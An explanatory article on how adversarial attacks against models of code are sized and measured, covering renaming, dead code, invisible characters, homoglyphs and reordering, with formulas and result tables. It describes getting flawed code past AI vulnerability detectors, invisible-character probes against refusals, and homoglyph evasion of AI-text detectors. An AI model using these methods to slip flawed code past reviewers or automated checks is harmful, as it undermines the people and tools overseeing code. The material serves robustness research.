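# Perturbation budgets for adversarial attacks on source code: what counts as an imperceptible change and how it is measured

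## Adversarial changes to code and the limits placed on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake about it, although a person would still judge it as before. Much of the early research dealt with images. In source code, an adversarial example is a program with a small change, called a perturbation, such as a renamed variable or an extra character that does not show on the screen. The perturbation budget is the upper limit that a researcher sets on the size of the change, either as a count (at most one variable) or as a percentage (at most 20% of the characters). Without a limit, a successful attack would prove little, since anyone can fool a model by making a program that people can't read either.

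Adversarial changes to code are a practical security concern because companies use models to check code for flaws before releasing it. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to exploit this. An attacker can put flawed code in a public repository, where a detector passes it as harmless and developers copy it. An attacker can also get a flawed package past the automatic checks of a distribution platform such as npm or PyPI. Both attacks work only if the flaw survives the change.

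Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, gave an early demonstration that is easy to follow. One of their targets was code2vec, a neural network that takes the body of a Java method and predicts the method's name. For a method that sorts a list of integers, code2vec predicted `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. The attack then renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`. Here is one line of the method before and after:

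```java
int temp = array[j];
int temp = ttypes[j];
```

The method still sorts, but code2vec now predicted the name `contains`, which suits a method that checks whether a collection holds an item, with a probability of 99.97%. This was a targeted attack because the attackers had chosen `contains` beforehand. A non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Across three networks, targeted attacks succeeded up to 89% of the time and non-targeted ones up to 94%. Those networks are far smaller than current language models and the percentages are out of date, but attacks are still set up the same way.

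In general terms, let x be the original program, y the correct verdict on it and M the model. The attacker looks for a changed program x′ such that

M(x′) ≠ y, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ B

where d measures how far apart the two programs are and B is the perturbation budget. Attacks on code usually add a further condition, functional equivalence: x and x′ must behave the same when they run. Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, set two limits at once. The size of the perturbation must stay below a maximum, and a score of likeness between x and x′ must not fall below a similarity threshold. Their formal conditions do not include functional equivalence, so a program can meet both limits and still do something different when it runs.

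The formula leaves open what d should count, and this is where code gives far more trouble than images do.

### Why images are the easier case

To a model an image is a grid of numbers, and numbers can move a little. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image models, changes every pixel at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The loss J measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient ∇ₓ J shows which way to change each pixel to make the answer worse, and ε sets the size of the change. On a scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 2 turns a grey value of 120 into 118 or 122. The result is always a valid image, and if ε is small enough, no one can see the change. The perturbation budget is ε, which is the same for every pixel.

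A program cannot be changed in such small steps. A model stores variable names as entries in a numbered list, and names in adjacent positions are not necessarily similar. Yefet and colleagues point out that the gradient with respect to a position in the list is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker cannot use it to choose a new name. They instead represented each name as a long row of zeros with a single 1 at the name's position. A gradient step on that row produces a score for every name in the list. The attack puts the name with the highest score into the program and checks whether the model's prediction has changed. If it has not, the attack repeats the process from the modified program.

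Code, unlike an image, must also follow a grammar. Removing one plus sign from `i++` stops a Java loop from compiling. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem et al., 2025) mentions changed indentation and a variable renamed in some places but not in others, either of which can stop a program from working. Comparable errors in English prose would only briefly irritate the reader.

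Yefet and colleagues also wrote that "every change is perceptible in code", so they limited themselves to one change, either renaming a variable or adding a declaration. This budget of 1 can still involve several edits, because renaming `array` in the sorting method means editing all nine places where it occurs. Their claim is right about names but does not hold for every kind of change. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) attacked language models by altering a text's encoding without changing how it looks on the screen.

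### Three readers and two channels

A compiler translates a program into instructions for the machine, and an interpreter does a similar job while the program runs. People read the program to review, repair or extend it, and a model may process it to judge or complete it. Every attack on code depends on the fact that a change can matter for one of these uses but not for another.

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) divides a program's content into two channels. The formal channel specifies what the computer executes. The natural channel, mainly names and comments, tells people what the code is for. Developers read both channels, but computers ignore the natural one. For example, a developer who sees a function correctly named `quicksort` doesn't need to step through the algorithm to find out what it does. As *NatGen* (2022) notes, the formal channel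 is exact enough that a programmer can rewrite code drastically without changing its meaning, which is rarely possible in natural language.

Renaming `array` to `ttypes` changes the natural channel but not the formal one. The compiled program behaves the same, and a person may find the new name odd but can still follow the loop. The model's output, however, depended more on that one name than on the whole sorting procedure. This is consistent with Jha and Reddy's view that models of code work mainly in the natural channel, but they were describing models from 2020 and 2021, such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, and the claim may not hold for later ones.

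A human reviewer may still reject an adversarial change that compiles and fools the model. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) cites an earlier finding that 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects failed review because they used bad names or broke coding conventions.

### What one line of code consists of

The readers also divide the text differently. Consider again the line

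`int temp = array[j];`

The line is stored as a sequence of 20 code points, the numbers that identify characters in Unicode. For example, the letter `a` is U+0061. On the screen, a person sees glyphs, the shapes that a font draws. This line has 17 visible glyphs because its three spaces draw nothing.

The compiler groups the characters into eight lexical tokens: `int`, `temp`, `=`, `array`, `[`, `j`, `]` and `;`. Some authors prefer the word lexeme. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) gives identifiers, literals, operators and words such as `if` and `else` as examples.

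A language model works with model tokens, which *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines as finite sequences of characters that belong to the model's vocabulary. The tokenizer typically splits text according to how often pieces occur together, not according to the grammar of Java. One tokenizer might keep `array` whole, join `]` and `;` into one token and split `ttypes` into `tt` and `ypes`, while another might split the same line differently. *TokDrift* (2025) tested nine language models for code on bug fixing, summarization and translation, using programs rewritten so that their division into model tokens changed but their meaning did not. The mismatch between tokens and grammar affected all nine models, including the larger ones.

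If an attacker inserts the invisible character U+200C between the two r's of `array`, the line has 21 code points but still 17 visible glyphs. Depending on the language, the compiler may treat the name as a different one or report an error. The tokenizer may split the name differently or fail to recognize one of the pieces. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes how, in ordinary text, characters outside a model's vocabulary become an "unknown" marker or the wrong word fragments. Relative to the original line, the insertion adds 5% to the code points, affects one of the eight lexical tokens (12.5%) and changes none of the visible glyphs.

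### The main kinds of attack

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) applies to code four attacks from Boucher and colleagues that work on single characters. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, includes all four.

- An invisible-character attack inserts code points that normally draw no glyph. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 characters that an attacker can use in this way.
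- A homoglyph attack replaces a character with a different code point whose glyph looks the same or nearly the same.
- A reordering attack stores characters in another order and adds a bidirectional control character, such as U+202E, so that the screen shows them in the original order.
- A deletion attack inserts a character together with a backspace (U+0008), which removes the character from view but not from the file.

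Other attacks leave visible traces.

- Renaming gives an identifier a new name wherever it occurs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, built a whole attack on it, with a random sampling procedure to find the names.
- Token substitution replaces individual lexical tokens with others, and need not preserve what the program does.
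- Dead-code insertion adds statements that have no effect on the result. In the sorting example, the unused declaration `int upperhexdigits;` was enough to make code2vec predict `escape` with a probability of 100%.
- Restructuring expresses the same computation in another form, for instance a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop, or an extra `if (1)` around a statement that would run anyway.

The table applies each attack to the same line. Angle brackets mark characters that the screen does not show as such.

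| Attack | The line as stored | Looks different? | Runs as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | `int temp = ar⟨U+200C⟩ray[j];` | No | Depends on the compiler |
| Homoglyph | `int temp = ⟨U+0430⟩rray[j];` (a Cyrillic letter) | Hardly or not at all | No, unless every `array` changes alike |
| Reordering | `yarra` between control characters, in place of `array` | No | No |
| Deletion | `int temp = arrayx⟨U+0008⟩[j];` | No, if the display obeys the backspace | No |
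| Renaming | `int temp = ttypes[j];` | Yes | Yes, if all nine places change |
| Token substitution | `int temp = array[i];` | Yes | No |
| Dead code | `int temp = array[j]; int upperhexdigits;` | Yes | Yes |
| Restructuring | `int temp; temp = array[j];` | Yes | Yes |

Attacks that do well in one of the last two columns tend to do badly in the other. Character-level attacks preserve the code's appearance but tend to break the program, unless the attacker confines them to places the compiler skips, such as comments. Renaming, dead code and restructuring are visible, though they leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Wen and colleagues could disregard broken programs because they asked GPT models whether a piece of code matched a description, which doesn't require the code to compile. Whether the program still works matters a great deal to an attacker who wants flawed code to run on someone's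 machine.

Attacks that aim for functional equivalence do not always achieve it. Jung and colleagues had a language model rewrite C and C++ code according to 19 rules, most of which restructure the code, and told it to preserve the behaviour. Of the rewrites, 97.19% compiled and 91.88% passed their unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the code does.

### The query budget

Studies of adversarial attacks often also report a query budget, which limits how many times the attacker may query the model while searching for x′. Readers can easily confuse it with the perturbation budget. The query budget matters most in the black-box setting, where the attacker can submit programs and observe the outputs but cannot access the model's internals. In the white-box setting, the attacker can access the internals and compute gradients, as Yefet and colleagues did.

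Jha and Reddy treat the number of queries as a sign of an attack's efficiency and the number of changed tokens as a sign of its imperceptibility, a word with several meanings in this literature. When they attacked CodeT5 on translation between Java and C#, the averages per program were as follows.

| Attack | Queries | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.95 | 2.90 |
| BERT-Attack | 163.5 | 5.28 |
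| CodeAttack | 36.84 | 2.55 |

These are the amounts the attacks used, not limits imposed on them. CodeAttack needed well under half as many queries as TextFooler, an attack designed for ordinary text, but it changed nearly as many tokens. Fewer queries would make almost no difference to a human reviewer, who sees the final program but not the failed attempts. Yefet and colleagues also allowed different amounts of searching, with two rounds of renaming against code2vec and ten against GNN-FiLM, a network that proved harder to mislead, but in both cases the finished program differed from the original by one variable name.

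The query and perturbation budgets do affect each other, however. An attacker with more queries can try more candidates of the same size, which improves the chance of finding one that works within a small perturbation budget. For example, AdvCodeGen keeps trying alternative rewrites of a program until the detector misses it or the attack reaches a retry limit set by the user. A success rate for renaming one variable therefore means something different after two attempts than after two thousand, even though the perturbation budget is the same.

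## What "imperceptible" can mean

Jha and Reddy treat the number of changed tokens as a sign of imperceptibility, but the number alone gives no information about what a person would fail to perceive. Researchers use the word for at least three standards, from the strictest to the weakest:

- Identical rendering means that the original and the changed program look the same on the screen. To test for it, a researcher draws both with the same software and font and compares the images.
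- Unnoticed difference means that the two versions look different but a reader does not notice. This test needs people, who see both versions and report whether anything has changed.
- Plausibility means that the changed program, seen alone, looks like code a developer might write. The people who judge it never see the original.

A change that meets a strict standard generally meets the weaker ones too, if the original looked like ordinary code. None of these standards requires functional equivalence, so a change can pass the strictest visual test and still break the program.

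### The definition in *Bad Characters*

Boucher and colleagues call a change to a text's encoding imperceptible if a standards-compliant rendering engine draws the text exactly as before, or if the visible change is "sufficiently subtle to go unnoticed by the average human reader using common fonts". A visible change that is merely plausible does not qualify. Boucher and colleagues objected to earlier attacks on text because single-character spelling mistakes look out of place and readers often find paraphrases odd.

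Software can settle whether two renderings are identical, but what the average reader notices is a question about people. Boucher and colleagues therefore offer two substitutes for the reader. A researcher can require that a computer vision model cannot tell the two images apart, or set a maximum pixel difference between them. If R(x) is the image of program x and p stands for a pixel, one way to write the pixel limit is

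max over p of |R(x)ₚ − R(x′)ₚ| ≤ τ

When τ = 0, the formula requires identical rendering. Larger values suit photographs better than text. In black text on a white background, almost any visible edit turns at least one pixel from white to black, a change of 255, which is the maximum. Replacing a full stop with a comma would therefore score about as high as replacing the whole line. Counting changed pixels instead can exaggerate small edits. If `byte` becomes `bytes`, the rest of the line moves one place to the right, and hundreds of pixels change although the reader sees one extra letter.

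A pixel limit also requires a fixed renderer. *vWitness* (2020), which uses computer vision to check what people see on web pages, shows how the same text varies between browsers in height, width, brightness, spacing and colour. An unchanged program could therefore exceed a strict pixel limit if the two screenshots came from different browsers.

Some evidence supports the vision-model substitute. Boucher and colleagues used VGG16, an image-recognition network, to convert every glyph in one font into a vector, then grouped glyphs whose vectors were close together. With good tuning, the groups resembled the official Unicode lists of confusable characters. However, this compares the model with a list, not with what readers notice in a page of code.

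### How appearance depends on fonts and software

Two programs can look identical on one computer and different on another because the fonts differ. The Latin `a` and the Cyrillic `а` usually have the same shape, but a font designer can draw them differently. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that fonts should draw with the same glyph and another of characters that people are likely to confuse even though the glyphs differ. An attacker who uses both lists is therefore applying two standards of imperceptibility, roughly that the change renders identically or that readers don't notice the difference.

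Whether an invisible character stays invisible also depends on the font, since a font could display each one's code number. Boucher and colleagues used GNU Unifont as a fixed reference, which covers most of Unicode and resembles other common fonts. They also distinguish characters designed to be invisible from characters for which a font has no glyph. Most software shows the latter as a placeholder, such as an empty box, that is easy to see.

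The character U+200C has no glyph, but inserting it can still change what the reader sees. Wen and colleagues explain that it separates two characters that a font would otherwise join into a ligature, a single combined shape. Some programming fonts draw `!=` as one joined sign, and inserting U+200C between the two characters can split it.

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested which Unicode characters are invisible when rendered. They wanted to hide marks in documents so that an owner could later find out whether someone had trained a model on them. They rendered each of the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and rejected any that drew a glyph or disturbed the layout. This left 130, but they warned that even for these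 "invisibility may be context-dependent", because some browsers and text editors show a glyph or a gap.

Far fewer characters worked in PDF files. With the font DejaVuSans, only 20 of the 130 characters both stayed invisible and could be extracted from the file, and with Helvetica only 2 did. Copying the text from a PDF viewer recovered all 20 characters in Evince, 6 in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox. All 130 survived on GitHub, where a great deal of source code is stored. An attacker needs characters that survive as well as stay invisible, since a character lost before the text reaches the model can't mislead it.

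Li and colleagues rejected U+202E because it alters the layout, but reordering attacks depend on it. Inserted alone into ordinary text, U+202E visibly reverses what follows. In a reordering attack, the stored characters are already backwards, so reversing them displays them in the normal order. A list of invisible characters is therefore not enough to decide whether an edit is invisible, since that depends on the whole edit and the text around it.

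### Differences that readers miss

Some substitutions need no unusual characters. Boucher and colleagues mention that a lowercase `l` often looks nearly the same as a capital `I`, and that `rn` can pass for `m` in most sans-serif fonts. Programmers usually work in fixed-width fonts, where `rn` takes two columns and `m` takes one, so the `rn` substitution mostly fails there. "Common fonts" in the *Bad Characters* definition should therefore mean fonts common among the people reading the text.

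What people notice also depends on where they look. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) tested this on phone screenshots, not on code. An attack on AI agents that operate mobile apps placed low-contrast text at the top of the screen. Of the 186 people who answered a questionnaire, 88.7% reported nothing abnormal at first. The others mentioned problems such as a missing back button, but no one mentioned the text. After the researchers told them where to look, 37.1% still could not see it, and about 21.5% could see it only after raising the brightness or zooming in.

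The percentages do not apply to code, because an attacker's visible changes there normally have full contrast. But no one noticed the image under one instruction, while at least some people noticed the same image under another, and there is little reason to think readers of code differ in this respect. A study that calls a perturbation unnoticed should therefore report whether its readers had the original beside them, how long they looked and whether they knew something had changed.

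### Code that a developer might have written

Many attackers do not need the changed program to resemble the original, because the reviewer has never seen the original. *NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who submits flawed code to a public project, where automatic detectors and human maintainers check it. The paper's standard is that an average developer could plausibly have written the code. Its attack rewrites `while` loops as `for` loops, swaps the two branches of an `if` statement and splits long calculations into steps. It does not insert dead code because the researchers assume, without testing, that people and analysis tools can easily spot it.

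On average, their rewrites increased the number of lines by 100%, compared with about 3.5% for ALERT, an attack that renames variables. All ten participants in a survey called the rewriting rules natural, but they judged short examples of each rule, not whole programs at double the length. An attack can also pass a plausibility check much more easily than a comparison with the original, which would make the doubled length obvious.

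*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates plausibility with one renamed variable. Its example is a C function that sums an array into a variable called `sum`. The loop condition is `i <= length` instead of `i < length`, so the function reads one item past the end of the array. In the illustration, a detector flags the function as vulnerable, then calls it safe when `sum` is renamed `tmp_sum` throughout. Programmers often use the name `tmp_sum`, so the new version looks ordinary on its own.

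HogVul only partly enforces plausibility. For some starting candidates, it picks names close in meaning to the original, as measured by FastText, which represents words as lists of numbers. For the others, it picks names at random from the same pool. In one example, `copy` becomes `copied` and then `copied_`, where the underscore makes the name a little less natural.

### Checking that the program behaves the same

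Yang and colleagues write the requirement of functional equivalence as F(c_adv) = F(c), where c is the original code, c_adv the changed code and F what a program does. This is hard to verify because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so researchers combine partial checks.

NATGVD first restricts its rewrites. It uses Clang, a C and C++ compiler, to parse the code into a syntax tree, and applies each rule only where the rule's constraints are satisfied. For example, one rule turns `a < b` into `b > a`, but the attack does not apply it to `f() < x`, because `f` might change `x`, and the result could then depend on which side the program evaluates first.

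Rath and colleagues then ran every output through Clang. All the files generated from Devign, a dataset of C functions from two open-source projects, compiled. Compiling rules out syntax errors and undefined names, but a program that compiles may still compute the wrong result. About 5% of Jung and colleagues' rewrites, for example, compiled but failed their unit tests. Unit tests can miss errors too, since they cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

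For NATGVD, two of the researchers compared 100 randomly chosen rewritten files with their originals by hand and judged every pair equivalent. This is useful evidence, but the sample is small. If 3% of all outputs were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faulty files about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In one experiment the attack turned 178 vulnerable functions into 28,828 variants, and 3% of these would be about 860 files. The restrictions on the rewrites make such a high rate unlikely, but the inspection cannot rule it out.

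### Five hard cases

The standards come apart most clearly when applied to the same changes.

Suppose an attacker replaces the first `a` in a variable called `array` with the similar-looking Cyrillic letter. In a font that draws the two letters alike, the change is invisible. The program still works if the attacker changes the name everywhere and the language permits Cyrillic letters in names, as Java and Python do. If the attacker misses one occurrence, the compiler treats it as a different variable and usually reports an error.

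Renaming `byte` to `bytes` adds one letter, which a reader could easily miss. Both names are plausible, although the plural suggests a collection and the singular suggests one item. In Python, however, `bytes` is a built-in type. If the same function calls `bytes(...)`, the renamed variable shadows the type and the call fails. The change to `tmp_sum` is easier to see because it more than doubles the length of the name, but the new name is just as plausible.

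A block of dead code is easy to see when the modified program is compared with the original. Some blocks are more plausible than others. An unused variable could be left over from earlier work, while ten lines under `if (0)` look suspicious. The program's behaviour stays the same provided that the code really is dead. By contrast, an invisible character that stops the program compiling can't be seen in software that hides it, but it doesn't preserve behaviour.

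| Change | Identical rendering | Unnoticed difference | Plausibility | Functional equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic `а` in `array` | Yes, if the font draws both letters alike | Yes, in most common fonts | Yes | Only if every occurrence changes and the language allows the letter |
| `byte` renamed `bytes` | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes, if every occurrence changes and `bytes` is not in use |
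| `sum` renamed `tmp_sum` | No | Unlikely beside the original | Yes | Yes, if every occurrence changes and `tmp_sum` is not in use |
| Block of dead code | No | No | Depends on the block | Yes |
| Invisible character that stops compilation | Yes, on software that hides it | Yes, on the same software | Yes, on the same software | No |

### The argument from small to unnoticed

Perturbation budgets limit the size of a change, whereas all three visual standards concern how people judge it. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the usual explanation: researchers use a distance as a proxy because asking people to check every adversarial example is slow and expensive. The paper adds that distances between pixels are considered a good proxy for images, but that imperceptibility is harder to ensure in text.

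1. The change is small, because it stays within the perturbation budget.
2. Small changes go unnoticed.
3. An unnoticed change leaves the right answer unchanged.
4. Therefore, a model that changes its answer has made a mistake.

A change can be within the budget without being small in any ordinary sense. Suppose the budget allows one rewrite in one place. Under NATGVD's rules, that rewrite could turn `k += 3` into `k = k + 3`, which adds three characters. It could also split `if (A || B)` into separate tests of A and B, which may require copying everything inside the original `if` statement and can add dozens of lines.

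*BadNL* (2020), a method for planting hidden triggers in the training data of language models, treats small changes as unnoticed ones. To keep its character-level triggers stealthy, it rejects any replacement word with an edit distance of more than 3 from the original. Applied to the name `sum`, the same limit would allow `xqz` (three substitutions) and exclude `tmp_sum` (four insertions), even though a reviewer would surely notice `xqz` first.

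A change can also be large and still escape notice. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, argues that a larger budget does not make encoding attacks easier to see, so the budget is effectively "free" compared with images. The title of *Bad Characters* has 41 visible characters, counting spaces, and 1,000 invisible ones. The perturbation is about 24 times the length of the visible text, but the title looks normal in software that hides the invisible characters.

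Size and visibility can be measured separately. *Out of Sight* (2026), which inserts invisible characters into content to disrupt AI crawlers, does so with two of its scores:

normalized edit distance = edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

visible share = inserted or modified characters not on a list of invisible ones ÷ all inserted or modified characters

Inserting U+200C into `array` gives a normalized edit distance of 1/6, or about 17%, and a visible share of 0. Changing `byte` to `bytes` gives a similar distance, 1/5 or 20%, but a visible share of 1. The visible share can also be misleading, because a Cyrillic `а` is not an invisible character and would count as fully visible even if the font draws it exactly like a Latin `a`. *Out of Sight* also compares how the text renders as plain text, Markdown and HTML.

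The most dangerous inference is that a change reviewers don't notice leaves the program's behavior unchanged, because it can lead researchers to count a model's correct answer as an error. For example, changing `i < length` to `i <= length` in a corrected version of Yang and colleagues' function reintroduces the flaw by adding a single character, which a tired reviewer might well miss. A detector that answered "safe" before the change and "vulnerable" after it would be correct both times, but a study that assumed the right answer was still "safe" would record a successful attack. In a more extreme case from Boucher's thesis, control characters make reviewers see a different program from the one the compiler reads.

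Researchers usually require the changed program to be functionally equivalent to the original as well as a small distance from it. Equivalence keeps the correct answer the same for questions about behaviour, since a program that behaves identically to a vulnerable one is also vulnerable. It is less reliable for questions about names and comments. For example, a model that flags misleading names should change its verdict when `sum` is renamed `average`, even though the program returns the same number.

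## Budgets counted in characters

The simplest way to limit a perturbation is to count characters. Researchers set either a fixed number for texts of any length or a percentage of the text's length. Boucher and colleagues used fixed numbers in their experiments on ordinary text, and Wen and colleagues used percentages in their experiments on JavaScript. Both groups ran the same four kinds of attack, but Boucher and colleagues' largest budgets are usually far smaller than Wen and colleagues' smallest.

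### Counting injections

Boucher and colleagues measured the budget in injections, each of which is one complete use of an attack. Their main experiments allowed zero to five injections. The number of characters in an injection depends on the attack.

| Attack | One injection | Characters involved |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | Insert U+200B, U+200C or U+200D | 1 inserted |
| Homoglyph | Replace one character with its homoglyph | 1 replaced |
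| Deletion | Insert an ordinary character and a backspace | 2 inserted |
| Reordering | Store two neighbouring characters in the wrong order and add control characters that correct the display | 10 inserted, 2 swapped |

The attacker must also decide where to put each injection. Boucher and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that starts with random candidates, combines their features and keeps the versions that do more damage. It needs only the model's outputs. With 32 candidates and at most 10 rounds, the search takes about 350 queries per text. A longer search would probably find stronger attacks, so the results are a lower bound on the damage each budget allows.

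In one example, they gave an English–French translation model the sentence "And I think about my father." They scored the output with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference. An invisible character after the first letter of "about" reduced the score from 100 to 19.3. The French output contained "bout de course" (the end of the line), probably because the model had received "bout" as a separate piece. With two invisible characters, one of which split "father" into "fat" and "her", the translation mentioned fatty tissue and scored 12.4. Three and four invisible characters both gave 1.9, and five gave 0.9, with output that was mostly the word "Et".

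Most of the loss in this example came from the first injection. Boucher and colleagues tested five open-source models and three commercial services, and concluded that one injection could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three could break most models. The tasks were translation, detecting toxic comments, recognizing names, classifying emotions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the last task, which has three possible answers, an attacker who wanted a particular answer would get it about 33% of the time with no injections and 80.0% of the time with five. These results are from 2021 and predate current language models.

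Invisible characters had no effect on the models for detecting toxic comments, names and emotions, whatever the budget. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers ignored these characters or that the models had been trained on text containing them. A character budget counts the characters the attacker inserts, even if some never reach the model.

Two testing tools also count injections. By default, TextAttack's version of the method allows one perturbation per text and sets no other constraint, such as a similarity threshold. garak, an open-source program that probes language models for weaknesses, also has a default budget of 1. It applies the four attacks to harmful requests and checks whether the model still refuses them.

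Boucher and colleagues used an evolutionary search, but garak uses a strategy its documentation calls "just try everything", which is practical only with a small budget. A 20-character line has 21 places for an invisible character, so with three characters to choose from there are 63 ways to make one insertion and 2,079 ways to make two. garak also considers at most 24 positions by default. A model that passes this test with the default settings has resisted single injections, but it might still fail with three or five.

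### Changing a percentage of the program

Wen and colleagues set the budget as a share b of the program's length L. The number of affected characters is

n = ⌊b × L⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. They used budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. For a program of 523 characters and a budget of 20%, b × L is 104.6, so n is 104.

Each attack starts at the first character of the program and works forwards. The invisible-character attack adds U+200C after each of the first n characters, and the deletion attack inserts a letter and a backspace before each one. The reordering attack reverses the first n characters and adds control characters so that they still display in their original order. The homoglyph attack only makes substitutions from Unicode's list of characters that should look alike, and its percentage is of the replaceable characters, not of the whole program.

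Wen and colleagues changed each program from the top down instead of searching for the most damaging positions. This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but it probably understates the damage an attacker could do by changing 20% of a program. It also ties the size of the change to its position. A 20% change affects only the opening, which in a short function usually includes the name and parameters, and each higher level adds changes further down. If a model does worse at 40% than at 20%, the cause could be the larger number of characters changed or the importance of the additional lines affected.

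The programs were 300 JavaScript solutions to puzzles from the programming practice site LeetCode. Wen and colleagues gave each model a program and a description of the puzzle, asked whether the two matched, and allowed only "yes" or "no". They used only matching pairs, so the right answer was always "yes".

The tests covered two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June 2023 and January 2024, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. All three models answered every question correctly when the code was unchanged. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from the June 2023 model (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) under each attack. The last column shows GPT-4o's highest score under any of the four attacks.

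| Budget | Reordering | Invisible characters | Deletions | Homoglyphs | GPT-4o, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.67 | 65.67 | 60.33 | 86.67 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 54.67 | 58.00 | 42.67 | 69.33 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 47.33 | 50.67 | 27.33 | 63.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 27.67 | 51.00 | 24.33 | 68.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 16.33 | 47.67 | 15.33 | 67.67 | 2.33 |

A budget of 20% is large compared with the counts in the earlier experiments. The following conversion assumes an attack that inserts one character at a time.

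| Length of text | Five injections as a percentage | 20% as a number of injections |
|---|---|---|
| 28 characters (the sentence about the father) | 17.9% | 5 |
| 300 characters | 1.7% | 60 |
| 2,000 characters | 0.25% | 400 |

A character count is useful for showing how little an attacker needs to do, which matters if one invisible character can get flawed code past a detector. A percentage is useful for comparing programs of different lengths, because it keeps the density of changes constant, so long programs are not tested more leniently than short ones. However, a later experiment with longer texts showed that difficulty can still vary when density is constant.

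### Whether a larger budget does more damage

For the GPT-3.5 models, a larger budget usually did more damage. Under the deletion attack, the June 2023 version got worse at every step. The January 2024 version had already fallen to 34.67% at a budget of 20%, and ended at 11.33%. The newer version was less robust to reordering, giving 496 correct answers out of 1,500 over the five levels, compared with 656 for the older version.

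Invisible characters and homoglyphs fit the pattern less well. The June 2023 model improved from 63.00% to 68.00% when the homoglyph budget rose from 60% to 80%. The January 2024 model improved from 48.33% to 56.67% when the budget for invisible characters rose from 80% to 100%. With 300 programs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so chance could explain the smaller reversals. It is less likely to explain the January 2024 model's rise of more than 8 points, or 25 programs.

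GPT-4o shows no useful relation between budget and damage, because its score fell from 100% to almost nothing at the lowest level and stayed there. Wen and colleagues calculated correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Three of the four coefficients for GPT-4o are about −0.65. This doesn't indicate a moderate, steady decline, since any fall from 100% to a flat line near zero gives about that value over these six levels. The paper reports −0.97 for the remaining attack, homoglyphs, but its scores give about −0.66.

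When Wen and colleagues left out the unchanged code, the coefficient for deletions became +0.94, which would suggest that GPT-4o did better with more perturbation. But its score had risen only from 0.67% to 1.33%, or from two programs to four.

GPT-4o's "no" is also hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues infer that the model detected the special characters and rejected the code because of them, possibly through a fixed safeguard that the GPT-3.5 models lacked. They acknowledge that their study design cannot establish the reason. The flat scores are consistent with their explanation, but GPT-4o still answered "yes" 51 times in 6,000 attempts, so a filter that always rejects such characters can't fully explain the results.

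Alternatively, "no" may have been a reasonable answer about the stored program. If U+200C splits the keyword `return`, a JavaScript engine no longer recognizes it, and the code doesn't do what the description requires. Wen and colleagues counted "yes" as correct because they wanted the model to judge the code as a person would see it.

Their confidence scores cannot settle the matter, because the scores don't reflect how sure the model was of its wrong answers. For each correct answer, they compared the probability the model assigned to "yes" with its average for unchanged code. For each wrong answer, they always recorded −100. GPT-4o's average for the unchanged programs in the reordering test was 80.92. At a budget of 40% it got every program wrong, so its reported confidence was 80.92 − 100 = −19.08.

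The experiment lacked two simple controls. If the odd characters had appeared only in comments, where they cannot affect what the program does, a "no" would have suggested that the model had detected them. Mismatched pairs would have revealed whether a model always answers "yes", even when it doesn't understand the code. Such a model would score 100% at every budget in this experiment and appear perfectly robust. A tendency to answer "yes" could explain some of the GPT-3.5 models' resistance to homoglyphs.

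The meaning of "no" also matters for security. A reviewer model that rejects any code containing strange characters fails Wen and colleagues' test, but an attacker could not use those characters to get flawed code approved.

### The missing range below 20%

Wen and colleagues tested no budgets between 0 and 20%, the range in which GPT-4o's score collapsed. Their results cannot show whether a single odd character would have been enough to cause the collapse, or whether the model would have tolerated a budget of 5%. For the GPT-3.5 models too, correctness fell more between 0 and 20% than between any later pair of levels in seven of the eight combinations of model and attack.

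An experiment on prose shows how much effect changes in this range can have. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes an attempt to get text past a detector of AI-generated writing by replacing letters with homoglyphs. The detector used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and caught all the samples before the change.

| Letters replaced | Average number of replacements | Samples that evaded the detector |
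|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% |

Evasion rose quickly as the size of the change increased to 15%, then levelled off. If the researchers had started at 20%, they would have seen a flat line and might have concluded that the size of the change made no difference. GPT-4o may not follow the same curve on JavaScript, and a study would need to test small changes, such as one character, 1% and 5%, to find out.

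### How a 100% change can be imperceptible

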